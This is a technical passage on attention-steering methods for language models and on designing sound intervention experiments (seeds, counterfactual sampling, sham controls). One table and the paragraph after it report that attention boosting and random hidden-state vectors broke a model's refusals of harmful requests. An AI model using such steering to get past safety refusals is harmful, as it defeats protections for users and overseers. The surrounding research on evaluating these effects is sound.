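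Timing makes the largest difference in the tool-selection results, where pooled AUROCs were lower before the choice than after it. The figures from before the choice are the relevant ones for explaining why an agent failed. Early measurements on the robot predict outcomes better, but the arm is already moving by then, so low attention to the target may mean that the robot is already heading for something else.

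Evidence from training is consistent with the idea that attention affects an agent's success, but does not prove it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a training objective that raised Qwen3-8B's success in unfamiliar settings by an average of 5.0 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The objective also increased the model's attention to the words that state the task, on identical prompts and responses, and made the model less likely to repeat an earlier action after the task had changed. However, training alters the whole network, so the extra attention could be a side effect of whatever made the agent better. Testing whether attention caused the improvement requires an experiment that changes the attention weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

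## How attention is reweighted

Attention steering means changing a model's attention weights while it runs, without retraining it. The researcher marks a segment of the prompt, and the software raises or lowers the weight that some or all heads give to it. Most of the published formulas do the same thing inside a single head, although they look quite different. They differ mainly in how strongly they change the weights and which heads they apply to.

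### Adding a constant to the logits

Take one head and one query token, and let p be the share of attention that a segment receives. Now add a constant δ, the additive attention bias, to the attention logit of every token in the segment. The softmax takes exponentials, and exp(s + δ) = e^δ × exp(s), so the segment's part of the total grows by the factor e^δ while the rest stays the same. The new share is

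p′ = p·e^δ / (p·e^δ + 1 − p)

For a segment that starts with 2% of the attention, this gives:

| δ | e^δ | New share of the segment | What every other token keeps of its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.13 | 89% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 0.53 | 48% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.98 | 1.7% |

Because the weights sum to one, the other tokens lose whatever the segment gains, each in the same proportion. In head A of the calendar example, a bias of 4 on `cancel_event` raises its share from 0.06 to 0.78, and every other token keeps 24% of its weight. The first token has the largest drop, from 0.70 to 0.17. The head was mostly idle before the boost and now copies heavily from a tool definition, which is one reason to doubt that a boosted model is working normally.

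InstABoost (Instruction Attention Boosting) applies this bias to an instruction in every head and layer. The additive formula appears in the third version of the 2025 paper by Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. The machine-learning conference ICLR lists the reworked paper for 2026 under a slightly different title, *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models*. Guardieiro and colleagues tune the multiplier M = e^δ between 1 and 20, so δ is at most 3.0. Chen applies the same kind of bias to tool definitions, with δ from −12 to 12. At δ = 8, the multiplier is about 150 times the largest one in the InstABoost tests, so the two papers' results reflect very different bias strengths.

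Guardieiro and colleagues also offer a theory of why boosting works. They treat the prompt as a collection of if-then rules, with attention selecting the rules whose conditions hold. If m of these rules come from the instruction and k from other text, the other text must be stronger by a factor of (m·e^δ + k)/(m + k) to override the instruction. With p = m/(m + k), this factor equals p·e^δ + 1 − p, the denominator of the share formula. In this simplified model, therefore, boosting divides the attention on everything outside the boosted segment by that factor. This includes attention on text needed for the task, so they can guarantee a correct result only while enough of it remains.

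### PASTA

PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach) is older and works on the weights after the softmax. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, multiply the weight of every token outside the marked segment by a small number α, and then divide all the weights by their new total C:

a′(t, j) = a(t, j) / C for tokens in the segment

a′(t, j) = α·a(t, j) / C for all other tokens

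C = p + α(1 − p)

PASTA multiplies the attention on tokens outside the segment by α, which changes the segment's share from p to p / (p + α(1 − p)). Dividing the top and bottom by α gives the share formula with 1/α in place of e^δ. Zhang and colleagues use α = 0.01, which is equivalent to a bias of log 100, or about 4.6, and raises a 2% share to 67%. InstABoost scales the segment up instead, which has the same effect within a head.

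Zhang and colleagues chose to multiply the attention weights because adding a large constant to them would make the marked tokens' weights almost equal. InstABoost avoids this problem because it adds its constant to the logits, which multiplies the weights and preserves their ratios within the segment.

### SpotLight and split-softmax

SpotLight sets the bias separately for each head and query token. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, choose a target share t. If the segment already has that much attention, the software does nothing. Otherwise it adds

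δ = log(t / p)

With this bias, p·e^δ is simply t, and the share formula becomes

p′ = t / (1 + t − p)

Since p is below t, the denominator is greater than 1 and the new share falls short of the target. It lies between t/(1 + t), for a segment that had almost no attention, and t. With a target of 30%, a segment that had 2% of the attention ends up with 23%. Reaching the target exactly would take a bias of log[t(1 − p) / (p(1 − t))], which here is 3.04 instead of 2.71. The shortfall does little harm, but it means SpotLight does not strictly enforce a minimum share, although Guardieiro and colleagues describe it as doing so.

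Venkateswaran and Contractor also tried scaling the weights after the softmax to match the target, and accuracy fell sharply as the target rose. They attribute the drop to adjusting weights instead of logits. But by PASTA's arithmetic, scaling the weights and renormalising them is the same as adding a bias to the logits, so something else must explain the difference. Their post-softmax version may have given the segment a larger share of attention, or left weights that didn't sum to one.

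Split-softmax comes from the study by Li and colleagues of chatbots that drift away from their system prompts. It has no threshold. It raises the system prompt's share p to a power k between 0 and 1, and shrinks the rest to fit:

a′(t, j) = a(t, j) · p^k / p for tokens in the system prompt

a′(t, j) = a(t, j) · (1 − p^k) / (1 − p) for all other tokens

At k = 1 nothing changes, and smaller values give a stronger boost. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.02 becomes 0.14, equivalent to a bias of 2.1, while a share of 0.5 becomes 0.71, equivalent to a bias of 0.9. The power also makes any decline proportionally smaller. If the system prompt's share fell from 0.20 to 0.05 over a conversation, split-softmax would make it fall from 0.45 to 0.22 instead.

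The methods differ most in heads that hardly attend to the segment at all. This table applies the formulas to heads with three different starting shares:

| Method and setting | Start at 0.0001 | Start at 0.02 | Start at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstABoost, M = 20 | 0.002 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| PASTA, α = 0.01 (chosen heads only) | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Constant bias, δ = 8 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
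| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Guardieiro and colleagues argue that InstABoost does not need to select heads, because a head that gives the segment a negligible share of its attention will change little. This holds in the first column at the strengths they use, but not at δ = 8. SpotLight raises the segment's share to nearly a quarter in every head where it was lower, including heads that were doing something unrelated.

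### Changing the keys instead

SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification) acts before the model compares queries with keys. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, first run the model on synthetic prompts where the same passage appears alone, with a question it answers, and with an irrelevant question. For each head they compare the keys of the passage's tokens across these conditions, using cross-covariance matrices and a standard decomposition of such matrices into directions ranked by strength. The strongest directions for the relevant question define a projection matrix P⁺, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies along them. The weakest directions for the irrelevant question define P⁻. On a real prompt, the key of each marked token becomes

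k′ = k + (g⁺P⁺k + g⁻P⁻k) / 2

where g⁺ and g⁻ set the strength. The attention logit changes by the dot product of the query with the added part, divided by √d. The change therefore depends on both tokens, and can even be negative if the query and the key point in opposite ways along the chosen directions, so no single δ describes SEKA. A variant, AdaSEKA, learns projections from four different datasets and mixes them according to the query of the last prompt token.

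Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, use a cruder edit that multiplies the instruction's keys by 100. This also multiplies the logits by 100, so 0.1 becomes 10 and −0.1 becomes −10. An instruction token with a negative logit therefore loses attention. The effect also saturates, with accuracy stable for factors from 10 to 100,000, so they control the strength by changing how many layers they edit.

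For each token the model writes, the DIRECTER method computes a choice with and without steering. It keeps the steered choice if that token's probability in the unsteered run is at least half that of the most likely token. Otherwise, it halves the number of edited layers and tries again. If no steered choice passes, it uses the unsteered output.

Two methods apply attention steering to tasks closer to those of agents. Attention Buckets, as Chen describes it, is based on the observation that tool calls fail more often when the right tool is at a position that gets little attention. It runs the model several times in parallel with different settings of its position encoding, which represents each token's position, and combines the runs. This raised tool-use performance on the ToolBench benchmark to GPT-4's level, but the method can't direct attention to a particular tool. Agent-Radar steers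 each agent's attention towards the relevant parts of the conversation history in dialogue among several agents.

### Masking

Masking reduces a segment's share of attention from p to zero. It is the limit of the additive bias as δ goes to minus infinity, where e^δ becomes zero and the weights of all other tokens grow by a factor of 1/(1 − p). Language models use masking to prevent tokens from attending to later ones. A large negative bias has nearly the same effect. For example, δ = −12 cuts a share of one half to about six millionths.

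How much information masking removes depends on which query tokens the mask covers. Suppose a mask hides the definition of `cancel_event` only from the tokens of the agent's answer. The user's question comes after the tool definitions, so its tokens have already copied information from the hidden definition, and the answer can still get that information from them. Hiding the definition from every later token in every layer prevents this. The result is close to deleting the definition, except that the remaining tokens keep their positions.

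Setting α = 0 in PASTA would make the chosen heads attend only to the marked segment. Zhang and colleagues advise against this because those heads would lose context that the model needs.

### Which heads and layers to change

Zhang and colleagues choose which heads to steer by testing each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks. They rank the heads for each task and keep those near the top of all four rankings. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so this takes about four million runs. When they took the top 400 heads for each task, 53 were on all four lists. Four random lists of that length would share about 24 heads. Some heads therefore seem useful across all four tasks, but a fair part of the selection may be luck.

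With PASTA, on a task that required JSON answers, steering all heads did worse than no steering, while steering only the selected heads helped a great deal. Venkateswaran and Contractor found almost the opposite with Llama 3.1 8B. Steering all heads in all layers did best, and steering a single head or all the heads of one layer often did worse than no steering. The models and tasks differ, but the strength of the steering may explain much of the disagreement. If a segment receives 2% of the attention, PASTA's factor raises its share to 67%, while SpotLight raises it to between 9% and 29% with targets from 0.1 to 0.4, the range Venkateswaran and Contractor tried. A model can probably tolerate the smaller change in every head more easily than the larger one.

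Layers are harder to treat separately, because a change in one layer affects those after it. The share formula is exact for the first layer that receives a bias. That layer then adds a different result to the residual stream, and the next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the altered vectors. The share p in the next layer's formula is therefore no longer the share from the original run, and attention between unmarked segments can shift too. When all layers receive a bias, the final attention pattern combines the direct effects of the biases with the effects of the changes they cause in later layers' inputs.

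Kang and Kim measure this spread by scaling the keys in one layer at a time and recording how far every layer's attention output moves. They count the direct effect separately from the effect passed on from earlier layers, and use these measurements to give each layer a sensitivity score. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, average accuracy was 77.5% without steering and 81.8% with DIRECTER, which drops the least sensitive layers first when the boost has to be weakened. Accuracy was 80.2% when layers were dropped in random order and 79.0% when the most sensitive were dropped first.

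The depth of the edited heads matters as well as their sensitivity. SEKA edits only heads whose keys change when the question becomes relevant, and these are mostly in the middle and late layers. Chen found that boosting attention to the correct tool helped in the last quarter of the layers and hurt in the first half. A bias applied only in late layers is also easier to interpret, because it doesn't change what earlier layers compute on the same text.

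### Access, software and cost

All of these methods need a model that runs on the researcher's own software, which rules out closed commercial models. A constant bias otherwise needs only a way to pass the model an additive mask, a table of numbers added to its attention logits. SpotLight must also read the current share of attention in every head before it can set the bias, so it computes the softmax twice.

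Some software accepts a mask without applying it. Chen found that Llama, Qwen, Yi and Mistral models apply a supplied additive mask but Phi-3 does not. An experimenter who missed this would see no change in the outcome and might conclude that attention to the segment has no effect. A simple check is to compare the recorded share with the one predicted by the share formula. The two should match almost exactly in the first biased layer, because its inputs are the same as in the original run.

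The fast attention software described earlier never stores the full table of weights, so it works with methods that edit the keys but not with methods that edit the table. Li, Niu and colleagues report that SEKA, which edits the keys, adds about 0.03 seconds per example, while PASTA, which edits the weights, adds 1.03 seconds and nearly doubles memory use.

Estimates of how much SpotLight slows a model differ. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that it took between 3% and 33% longer than the plain model. Kang and Kim found it less than half as fast as DIRECTER, which runs about 16% slower than the plain model, so SpotLight ran at under 42% of the plain model's speed. Venkateswaran and Contractor timed one request at a time with optimisations switched off, which probably slowed their plain model and made SpotLight's slowdown look smaller.

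### Gains and losses in instruction following

In the original results on the JSON task, PASTA raised the share of LLaMA-7B's answers in the right format from 60.0% to 96.6%, and the share that also named the correct occupation from 54.9% to 85.1%. With GPT-J, format accuracy rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, but correct answers fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. Li, Niu and colleagues later found that an empty response could score well on another of PASTA's tests, in which the model had to change the pronouns in a text, and they corrected the scoring before using the test.

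In its own tests, SpotLight also raised the IFEval scores of all seven models, for example from 42% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B. The score is the percentage of prompts for which the model followed every instruction. But when Kang and Kim re-ran both methods with their recommended settings on the same model and benchmark, both made the model worse. The table also includes GSM8K-Format, a test they built from school mathematics problems with a required answer format.

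| Method | IFEval, all instructions followed | GSM8K-Format, right format | GSM8K-Format, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Asterisks around the instruction | 75.3 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 74.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA, α = 0.01 | 66.7 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, α = 0.1 | 76.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
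| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

The damage comes largely from reweighting attention too strongly. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers PASTA's equivalent bias from 4.6 to 2.3, and this change alone turns a loss of 6.8 points on IFEval into a gain of 3.0. For SpotLight, Kang and Kim took 0.3 as the official target and reached 0.1 by tuning, whereas Venkateswaran and Contractor chose a target for each task from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Kang and Kim tuned on IFEval itself, so the tuned methods' IFEval scores are somewhat inflated. GSM8K-Format is the fairer test of these settings, and both tuned methods still lose correct answers on it.

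The starting points are harder to reconcile. Kang and Kim's unsteered model follows all the instructions in 73.5% of the prompts, while Venkateswaran and Contractor's reaches 42%, and only 51% with SpotLight. Both teams used a language model to rewrite the prompts so that instructions stood apart from the task, but they used different ones, and the rewriting may account for some of the gap. Whatever the reason, a gain from a baseline of 42% may consist partly of repairing a problem that a better prompt would not have had. Ordinary prompting is also a strong competitor. Putting asterisks around the instruction achieves more than half of the tuned methods' gain on IFEval, and worked examples match DIRECTER on the mathematics test. (Asterisks did not help the larger Qwen models, though.)

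Guardieiro and colleagues compared the methods on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B. These are average success rates by type of task:

| Type of task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Expressing an emotion | 0.693 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| Answering harmful requests | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.594 |
| Question answering | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
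| Avoiding toxic text | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.620 |

InstABoost looks the safest of the three, but it did not improve question answering or toxicity. The comparison also favours it over PASTA, because they tuned InstABoost's strength but left PASTA at α = 0.01, the setting that did badly for Kang and Kim. They also tuned SpotLight, which had trouble at higher strengths. With a target of 0.4, a model that was told to sound sad and asked how it defines art talked only about its sadness. The share formula would suggest this result, because at that target every head has to give the instruction at least 0.4/1.4, or 29%, of its attention.

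The large gain on harmful requests is weaker evidence about attention than it seems, because many kinds of disturbance can apparently break a refusal. Guardieiro and colleagues also tested methods that add a vector to the model's hidden state, and adding a random vector succeeded on 0.825 of the harmful-request tasks, well above InstABoost.

Kang and Kim ran a similar control on IFEval, applying DIRECTER to randomly chosen prompt tokens instead of the instruction. Accuracy averaged 79.2%, with a spread of 1.1 points, compared with 77.5% without steering and 81.8% when steering the instruction. Boosting the right segment clearly matters, but up to two fifths of the gain may have come from disturbing the model, regardless of which tokens were boosted.

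## What a fixed seed holds constant in an intervention experiment

As Kang and Kim's random-token control suggests, almost any disturbance inside a language model changes some of its outcomes, so a run that fails before reweighting and succeeds afterwards may have succeeded by luck. Researchers usually guard against this by running the agent twice with the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, and changing only the attention weights. How well this works depends on which seed they fix and how long the two runs remain comparable.

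### The ideal comparison

Write the outcome of a run as

Y = f(x, a, u)

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Here x stands for everything in place at the start (the model, the prompt and the state of the environment), a for the attention setting, and u for all the random draws during the run. Together they determine the outcome. The effect of an additive attention bias δ on one particular run is then

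f(x, δ, u) − f(x, 0, u)

The effect of the bias on a single run is 1 if it turns failure into success, −1 if it turns success into failure, and 0 if the outcome stays the same. The average effect over many tasks and random draws is easier to measure because the draws don't have to be matched. Researchers can run the unmodified agent on some draws and the steered agent on others, then compare their success rates.

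The two quantities belong to different levels of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies to text generation. Association, the lowest level, covers patterns in data, such as those an AUROC measures. Intervention covers what happens in general when someone changes the system. Counterfactuals concern a single past case, such as whether the calendar agent that called `delete_reminder` this morning would have called `cancel_event` if its attention had been different. Ravfogel and colleagues criticize work on language models for using these terms loosely. The distinction matters here because a question about why one run failed is counterfactual, while most experiments measure average effects.

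### Which seed?

"We fixed the seed" can mean several things:

| Seed | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Task seed | The tools, requests and wordings that a program generates for the test |
| Sampling seed | The draws that pick each token from the model's probabilities |
| Environment seed | The starting state of the simulated world, such as its files and passwords |
| Control seed | The random heads or text segments that serve as a comparison |

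The seed used in training also matters. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small model six times with different seeds, and the method picked out different heads for the same retrieval task each time. A list of important heads therefore applies to one trained model and may be useless for a model trained the same way with another seed.

Chen uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the choice of token does not depend on u and no sampling seed is needed. In the main reweighting runs, Chen gives the model the opening of a call to each tool in turn, rather than letting it write freely, and counts the tool whose name has the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. Chen uses seeds to generate the tasks, so repeating the experiment with another seed shows whether the result holds for other tasks from the same generator, which draws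 on 24 tools. It gives no information about sampling variation, because the model's choices involve no sampling.

It is unclear how many seeds the reweighting runs used. Chen's main text reports results for three seeds on each of two models, and the limitations section calls the causal runs multi-seed, but the reproducibility appendix lists them as single-seed. Perhaps the three-seed runs were a small separate check.

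For each seed, Chen reports the rank correlation between δ and the probability of the correct tool, and all six values are 0.964. With seven values of δ, swapping one neighbouring pair in an otherwise perfect order gives 1 − 6 × 2 / (7 × 48) = 0.964, so each curve has one neighbouring pair out of order. These identical correlations would be a weak check in any case, because the curves could differ a good deal in height and still produce them.

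### Where the pairing breaks

For agents that do sample, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, separate the two ingredients of each step. The model turns the text so far into a probability distribution Dᵢ, and the sampler combines it with a random draw Uᵢ to pick the next token:

Tᵢ = g(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)

Fixing the sampling seed fixes the random draw Uᵢ at every token position i. Reweighting attention changes the next-token distribution Dᵢ, but often too little to change the sampled token. Once a token does change, every later distribution is conditioned on different text, so the same draws are applied to different choices. For example, if the steered run adds a single word, the content after it lines up with different draws, and a draw that picked a tool name in the original run may pick a punctuation mark.

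Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed the captain's name to Maeve in the first sentence, and regenerated the rest with the same random draws. The new text matched the old for about a sentence and a half and then diverged, with Maeve getting back a lost love where Lyra had lost everything for gold. Deleting the word "trusty" from the first sentence changed nothing else until the last few words. So two runs can match for a long time or hardly at all, and it is difficult to predict which.

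Changes inside the model have the same effect. Ravfogel and colleagues edited the weights of GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then compared continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences before and after the edit, using the same random noise. Ideally, the edit would have left these continuations unchanged, but the normalised edit distance between the old and new sentences was 10–15%, even though this was the most precise type of intervention they tested. The continuations were at most 25 tokens long, whereas an agent writes thousands of tokens.

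With agents, the environment diverges as well. If the steered calendar agent calls `cancel_event` and the untouched one calls `delete_reminder`, their next prompts contain different tool results. An environment seed gives both agents the same starting state, but what each one encounters after that depends on its actions.

This affects late interventions most. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied security agents that must find a piece of information in a simulated computer system and use it many steps later. They first restored the information just before it was needed. Both runs got that far in only two of five matched pairs, and those runs all succeeded with or without the restored information, so the test was almost uninformative. They then moved the intervention to just after the second completed command.

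Another solution is to compare single decisions, as in Chen's τ-bench test, where earlier mistakes could not make the runs diverge. This keeps the runs paired, but it removes the compounding errors that make long tasks hard.

### One random draw, several answers

Even for a single token, "the same draw" does not have a unique meaning. Suppose a boost to `cancel_event` changes the calendar agent's probabilities as follows:

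| Tool | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `delete_reminder` | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| `cancel_event` (correct) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| `search_calendar` | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Inverse transform sampling, a common sampling method, lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one at a random point. Suppose the point is 0.35 and the options follow the table's order. Before the boost, `delete_reminder` covers 0 to 0.5, so the agent makes the wrong call. After the boost, it covers only 0 to 0.3, so the same point falls on `cancel_event`, the correct call.

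If the order is instead `search_calendar`, `delete_reminder`, `cancel_event`, then `delete_reminder` covers 0.2 to 0.7 before the boost, and the same draw gives the same wrong call. After the boost, `delete_reminder` covers 0.1 to 0.4, so the call is still wrong. The order is arbitrary and depends on how the software numbers its vocabulary, yet it determines whether the boost appears to correct the call in this run.

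Gumbel-max sampling does not depend on the order of the options. It adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the choices follow the original probabilities. If the three numbers are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.3, the totals are 0.31, −1.00 and −1.91 before the boost and −0.20, −0.31 and −2.60 after it, so `delete_reminder` is chosen again, by a narrow margin.

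Over many draws, the boost raises the success rate from 30% to 60% under all these schemes, but the outcomes of individual runs differ. Of the runs that originally called `delete_reminder`, the boost repairs 40% under the first ordering, 60% under the second and 41% under Gumbel-max. Comparing success rates cannot show which figure is right, because the rates are the same under every scheme. Ravfogel and colleagues point out more generally that data from interventions cannot determine counterfactuals without an assumption about the sampling mechanism.

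Both teams prefer Gumbel-max because it has counterfactual stability, which means the choice can switch to another token only if that token's probability has risen relative to the original token's. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, the model picks token A when A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. If an intervention raises A's probability to 0.7, the same draw must give A again. This is a sensible convention, but other schemes have the property too, and common shortcuts that exclude unlikely tokens can break it.

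Replaying a run with the same Gumbel draws also favours the token originally chosen. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that such token-level counterfactuals always increase that token's probability. In the calendar example, `delete_reminder` has a probability of 0.3 after the boost in a fresh run, but 0.59 in a replay of a run that had already chosen it. Replaying those failures with the same draws would therefore give a recovery rate of 41%, compared with 60% for fresh draws. Researchers who report a recovery rate for sampled runs should state which they used.

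### Rounding errors

A fixed seed does not always reproduce a run, even without an intervention, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. That order may vary with the hardware and with how many requests the machine is processing together. Chen's models use a number format called bf16, which keeps only about eight binary digits. In this format 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice to 256 gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first and then 256 gives 258. Software usually keeps more digits during long sums and rounds later, but the order can still affect the result.

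The differences are normally tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied, because a change in the last digit can then reverse their order. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, since it always picks the top-ranked token, however small its lead. Once one token changes, the texts diverge as described above. Researchers who use a hosted model, as Shao and colleagues did with Google's Gemini, have even less control over these conditions.

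The simplest precaution is to run the baseline twice and count how many outcomes change. The baseline should also go through the same code as the steered run, with δ set to 0, because a different attention routine may add the same numbers in a different order. Chen's experiment includes a δ of 0 for each of two target segments, which amounts to running the same unsteered baseline twice. Comparing the two would have measured the rounding noise without extra runs, but Chen doesn't report a comparison.

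### The selection trap

The most serious mistake is to test an intervention only on runs that failed. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. It succeeds on 60 and fails on 40. Now apply a disturbance that has no real effect on the agent's ability and merely redraws its luck:

| First run | Tasks | Succeed after the disturbance | Fail after the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
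| Failure | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Success | 60 | 36 | 24 |

The disturbance turns 24 of the 40 failures (60%) into successes, but it also turns 24 of the 60 successes into failures, so the total number of successes stays at 60. An experiment that tested only the failures would miss the losses in the second row, and the 60% recovery rate would look impressive.

Fixing the seed makes the role of chance harder to notice. If the researchers rerun the 40 failures with the same seed and no intervention, all 40 fail again (rounding aside) because the random draws are the same. This makes the failures look more stable than they are. Any disturbance large enough to change an early token can change the outcome by chance, whether or not it has anything to do with the right segment.

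The overall success rate doesn't determine the expected rate of false recovery either, so that rate has to be measured. Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 tasks always succeed and the other 50 succeed 20% of the time. The agent again succeeds on 60, but the same disturbance would recover only 8 of the 40 failures and break 8 of the successes.

Greedy decoding doesn't remove the problem, because changing the prompt or the attention weights can flip close decisions in either direction. In one of Chen's comparisons on BFCL, moving the correct tool to the top of the list recovered 18.2% of 198 failures and broke 5.1% of 702 successes. Each percentage comes to 36 tasks, so accuracy stayed at 78.0%.

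In *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues show how a control can catch false recoveries. They studied audio models that hear a background sound, such as rain, in the first turn of a conversation and must identify it several turns later. They changed the attention of the final position in Qwen2.5-Omni on 80 failed cases at each of three conversation lengths. The table gives accuracy without intervention and the change in percentage points for each intervention.

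| Intervention | 4 turns | 8 turns | 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Boost the turn with the sound | +1.3 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Suppress the user's other turns | 0.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 |
| Boost a random other turn | −1.3 | 0.0 | +1.2 |

An exact repeat would score zero on the "failed" cases, but 10 to 12 of the 80 were correct without any intervention. Xiao and colleagues don't explain this; rounding, sampling or a change in how the software read the answers could each produce it. If they had assumed a baseline of zero, they would have credited the boost with rescuing 11 of the 80 cases at four turns, although 10 were correct without it. The measured gain is one case, no more than the gain from boosting a random turn at 16 turns.

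This is good evidence against a large benefit from the boost tested, but it doesn't exclude a modest one, since the 95% confidence interval at four turns runs from −5.0 to +7.5 points. The boost was also fairly weak, as it multiplied attention by at most 8, equivalent to a δ of 2.1, and applied to one layer at a time.

### Counting fixes and breaks

The remedy is to run the intervention on every task and report recovery and damage together, preferably as counts. McNemar's test then assesses whether chance could explain the difference between the two. It uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. A disturbance with no overall effect should fix failed tasks as often as it breaks successful ones, and the test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be in that case.

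Across 900 tasks, Chen's method of using attention to decide uncertain tool choices fixed 128 and broke 21, a net gain of 107 tasks, or 11.9 percentage points. If the method had no real effect, the 149 changed tasks would split about evenly between fixes and breaks, with an expected 74.5 of each and a standard deviation of √149 / 2 = 6.1. The 128 fixes are almost nine standard deviations above that expected count, and the exact test gives a probability of 6.5 × 10⁻²⁰. In the selection-trap example, 24 fixes and 24 breaks would be no evidence of an effect.

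The 900 tasks are the same 300 run on each of three models, so they are not fully independent. If the same tasks had changed in the same way on all three models, the effective counts would be closer to 43 and 7. That is still about five standard deviations from an even split, so the conclusion holds here, though it might not in a smaller study.

A fixed seed can reduce the number of tasks an experiment needs. If a share c of N tasks changes outcome by chance, the net change has a standard error of about √(c/N). In the example with new random draws, c is 0.48, so 100 tasks give a standard error of 6.9 points, and reducing it to 2 points would take 1,200 tasks. If a fixed seed keeps the outcome the same in most pairs of runs, so that only 10% change by chance, 250 tasks are enough to reach 2 points. Imperfect pairing is still useful because it reduces noise without creating bias, provided the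 researchers keep all the tasks.

However, more seeds and more tasks are not interchangeable. Running ten sampling seeds on one task gives a good estimate of the agent's chance of success on that task but provides little information about its chance on any other.

### Sham interventions

McNemar's test can show that an intervention changed the success rate, but not that the intervention's content was responsible, since any change of that size might help. A sham intervention controls for this by disturbing the model equally in a way that should be irrelevant to the task, like the random turn in the audio study.

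Shao and colleagues included a sham intervention in their paired runs, though they intervened by adding a text message, not by changing attention. For each of 92 environment seeds, they ran the agent with no message, with a message explaining which services used which protocol, and with an irrelevant message of the same length as the sham. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 87 pairs were usable for comparing the two messages. The agent found the information it needed only with the helpful message in 29 pairs, and only with the irrelevant message in 3. The probability of a split this uneven by chance is about 3 in a million.

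Their pilot with five seeds shows why small controls mislead. The agent found the information in four runs with the irrelevant message and two with no message, which suggested that any message helped. In the full study, it found the information in 55 of 85 runs with the irrelevant message and 62 of 85 without one. When they repeated the whole design on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the helpful message did harm, with 1 pair in its favour and 19 against, so a well-controlled effect in one model can evidently reverse in the next.

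A single random control can be just as misleading. In Pythia 1B, a small open model, Xu switched off heads that help the model continue a repeated pattern. As a control, Xu switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer. The model's normal accuracy on this test was 4.05%. With the control heads from one seed switched off, it rose to 36.05%, which would suggest that switching off random heads improves accuracy about ninefold. Eight further seeds gave a mean of 8.02%, with results ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu looked for a mechanism behind the 36.05% result but found no consistent one.

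Xu recommends at least five seeds whenever a control has a large effect or one in an unexpected direction. A control that lands near the baseline by luck meets neither condition, so it would not be repeated. Five seeds would also not have been enough for Pythia. With a standard deviation of 8.2 points, the mean of five has a standard error of 3.7 points, almost as large as the baseline. In another of Xu's models, OLMo 1B, all eight results fell between 0.75% and 1.95%, so one seed would have been enough.

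Giving the sham segment the same δ as the real one does not move the same amount of attention. A δ of 4 raises a 2% share to 53%, but a 0.1% share only to 5%, by the share formula. A sham matched on δ can therefore be a much smaller disturbance than the real intervention, which makes the real one look more specific than it is. It would be better to match the two on how much attention they move.

### Varying the dose

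A dose-response design repeats the experiment at several strengths and in both directions. If attention to the correct tool influences the choice, a positive δ should make the model more likely to choose that tool, and a negative δ less likely. If the intervention only disrupts the model, performance should fall in both directions. Chen applied seven values of δ, from −12 to 12, to a wrong tool as well as the correct one. The wrong tool is a stronger control than an irrelevant segment, because boosting attention to it should make the correct choice less likely.

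This design produced 13,440 trials from four models, but they are far from independent. The trials for each model use only 80 tasks, with the correct tool in three positions, and repeat them for every combination of δ and target. Confidence intervals should use the task as the unit, since the fourteen trials on one prompt share all of that prompt's peculiarities.

If the response is identical at every δ, the intervention may not have changed the attention at all. Phi-3.5, whose software ignored Chen's mask, gave the correct tool a probability of 0.164 at every δ and for both targets, about the same as random guessing among six tools.

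## Raising and lowering attention to one tool

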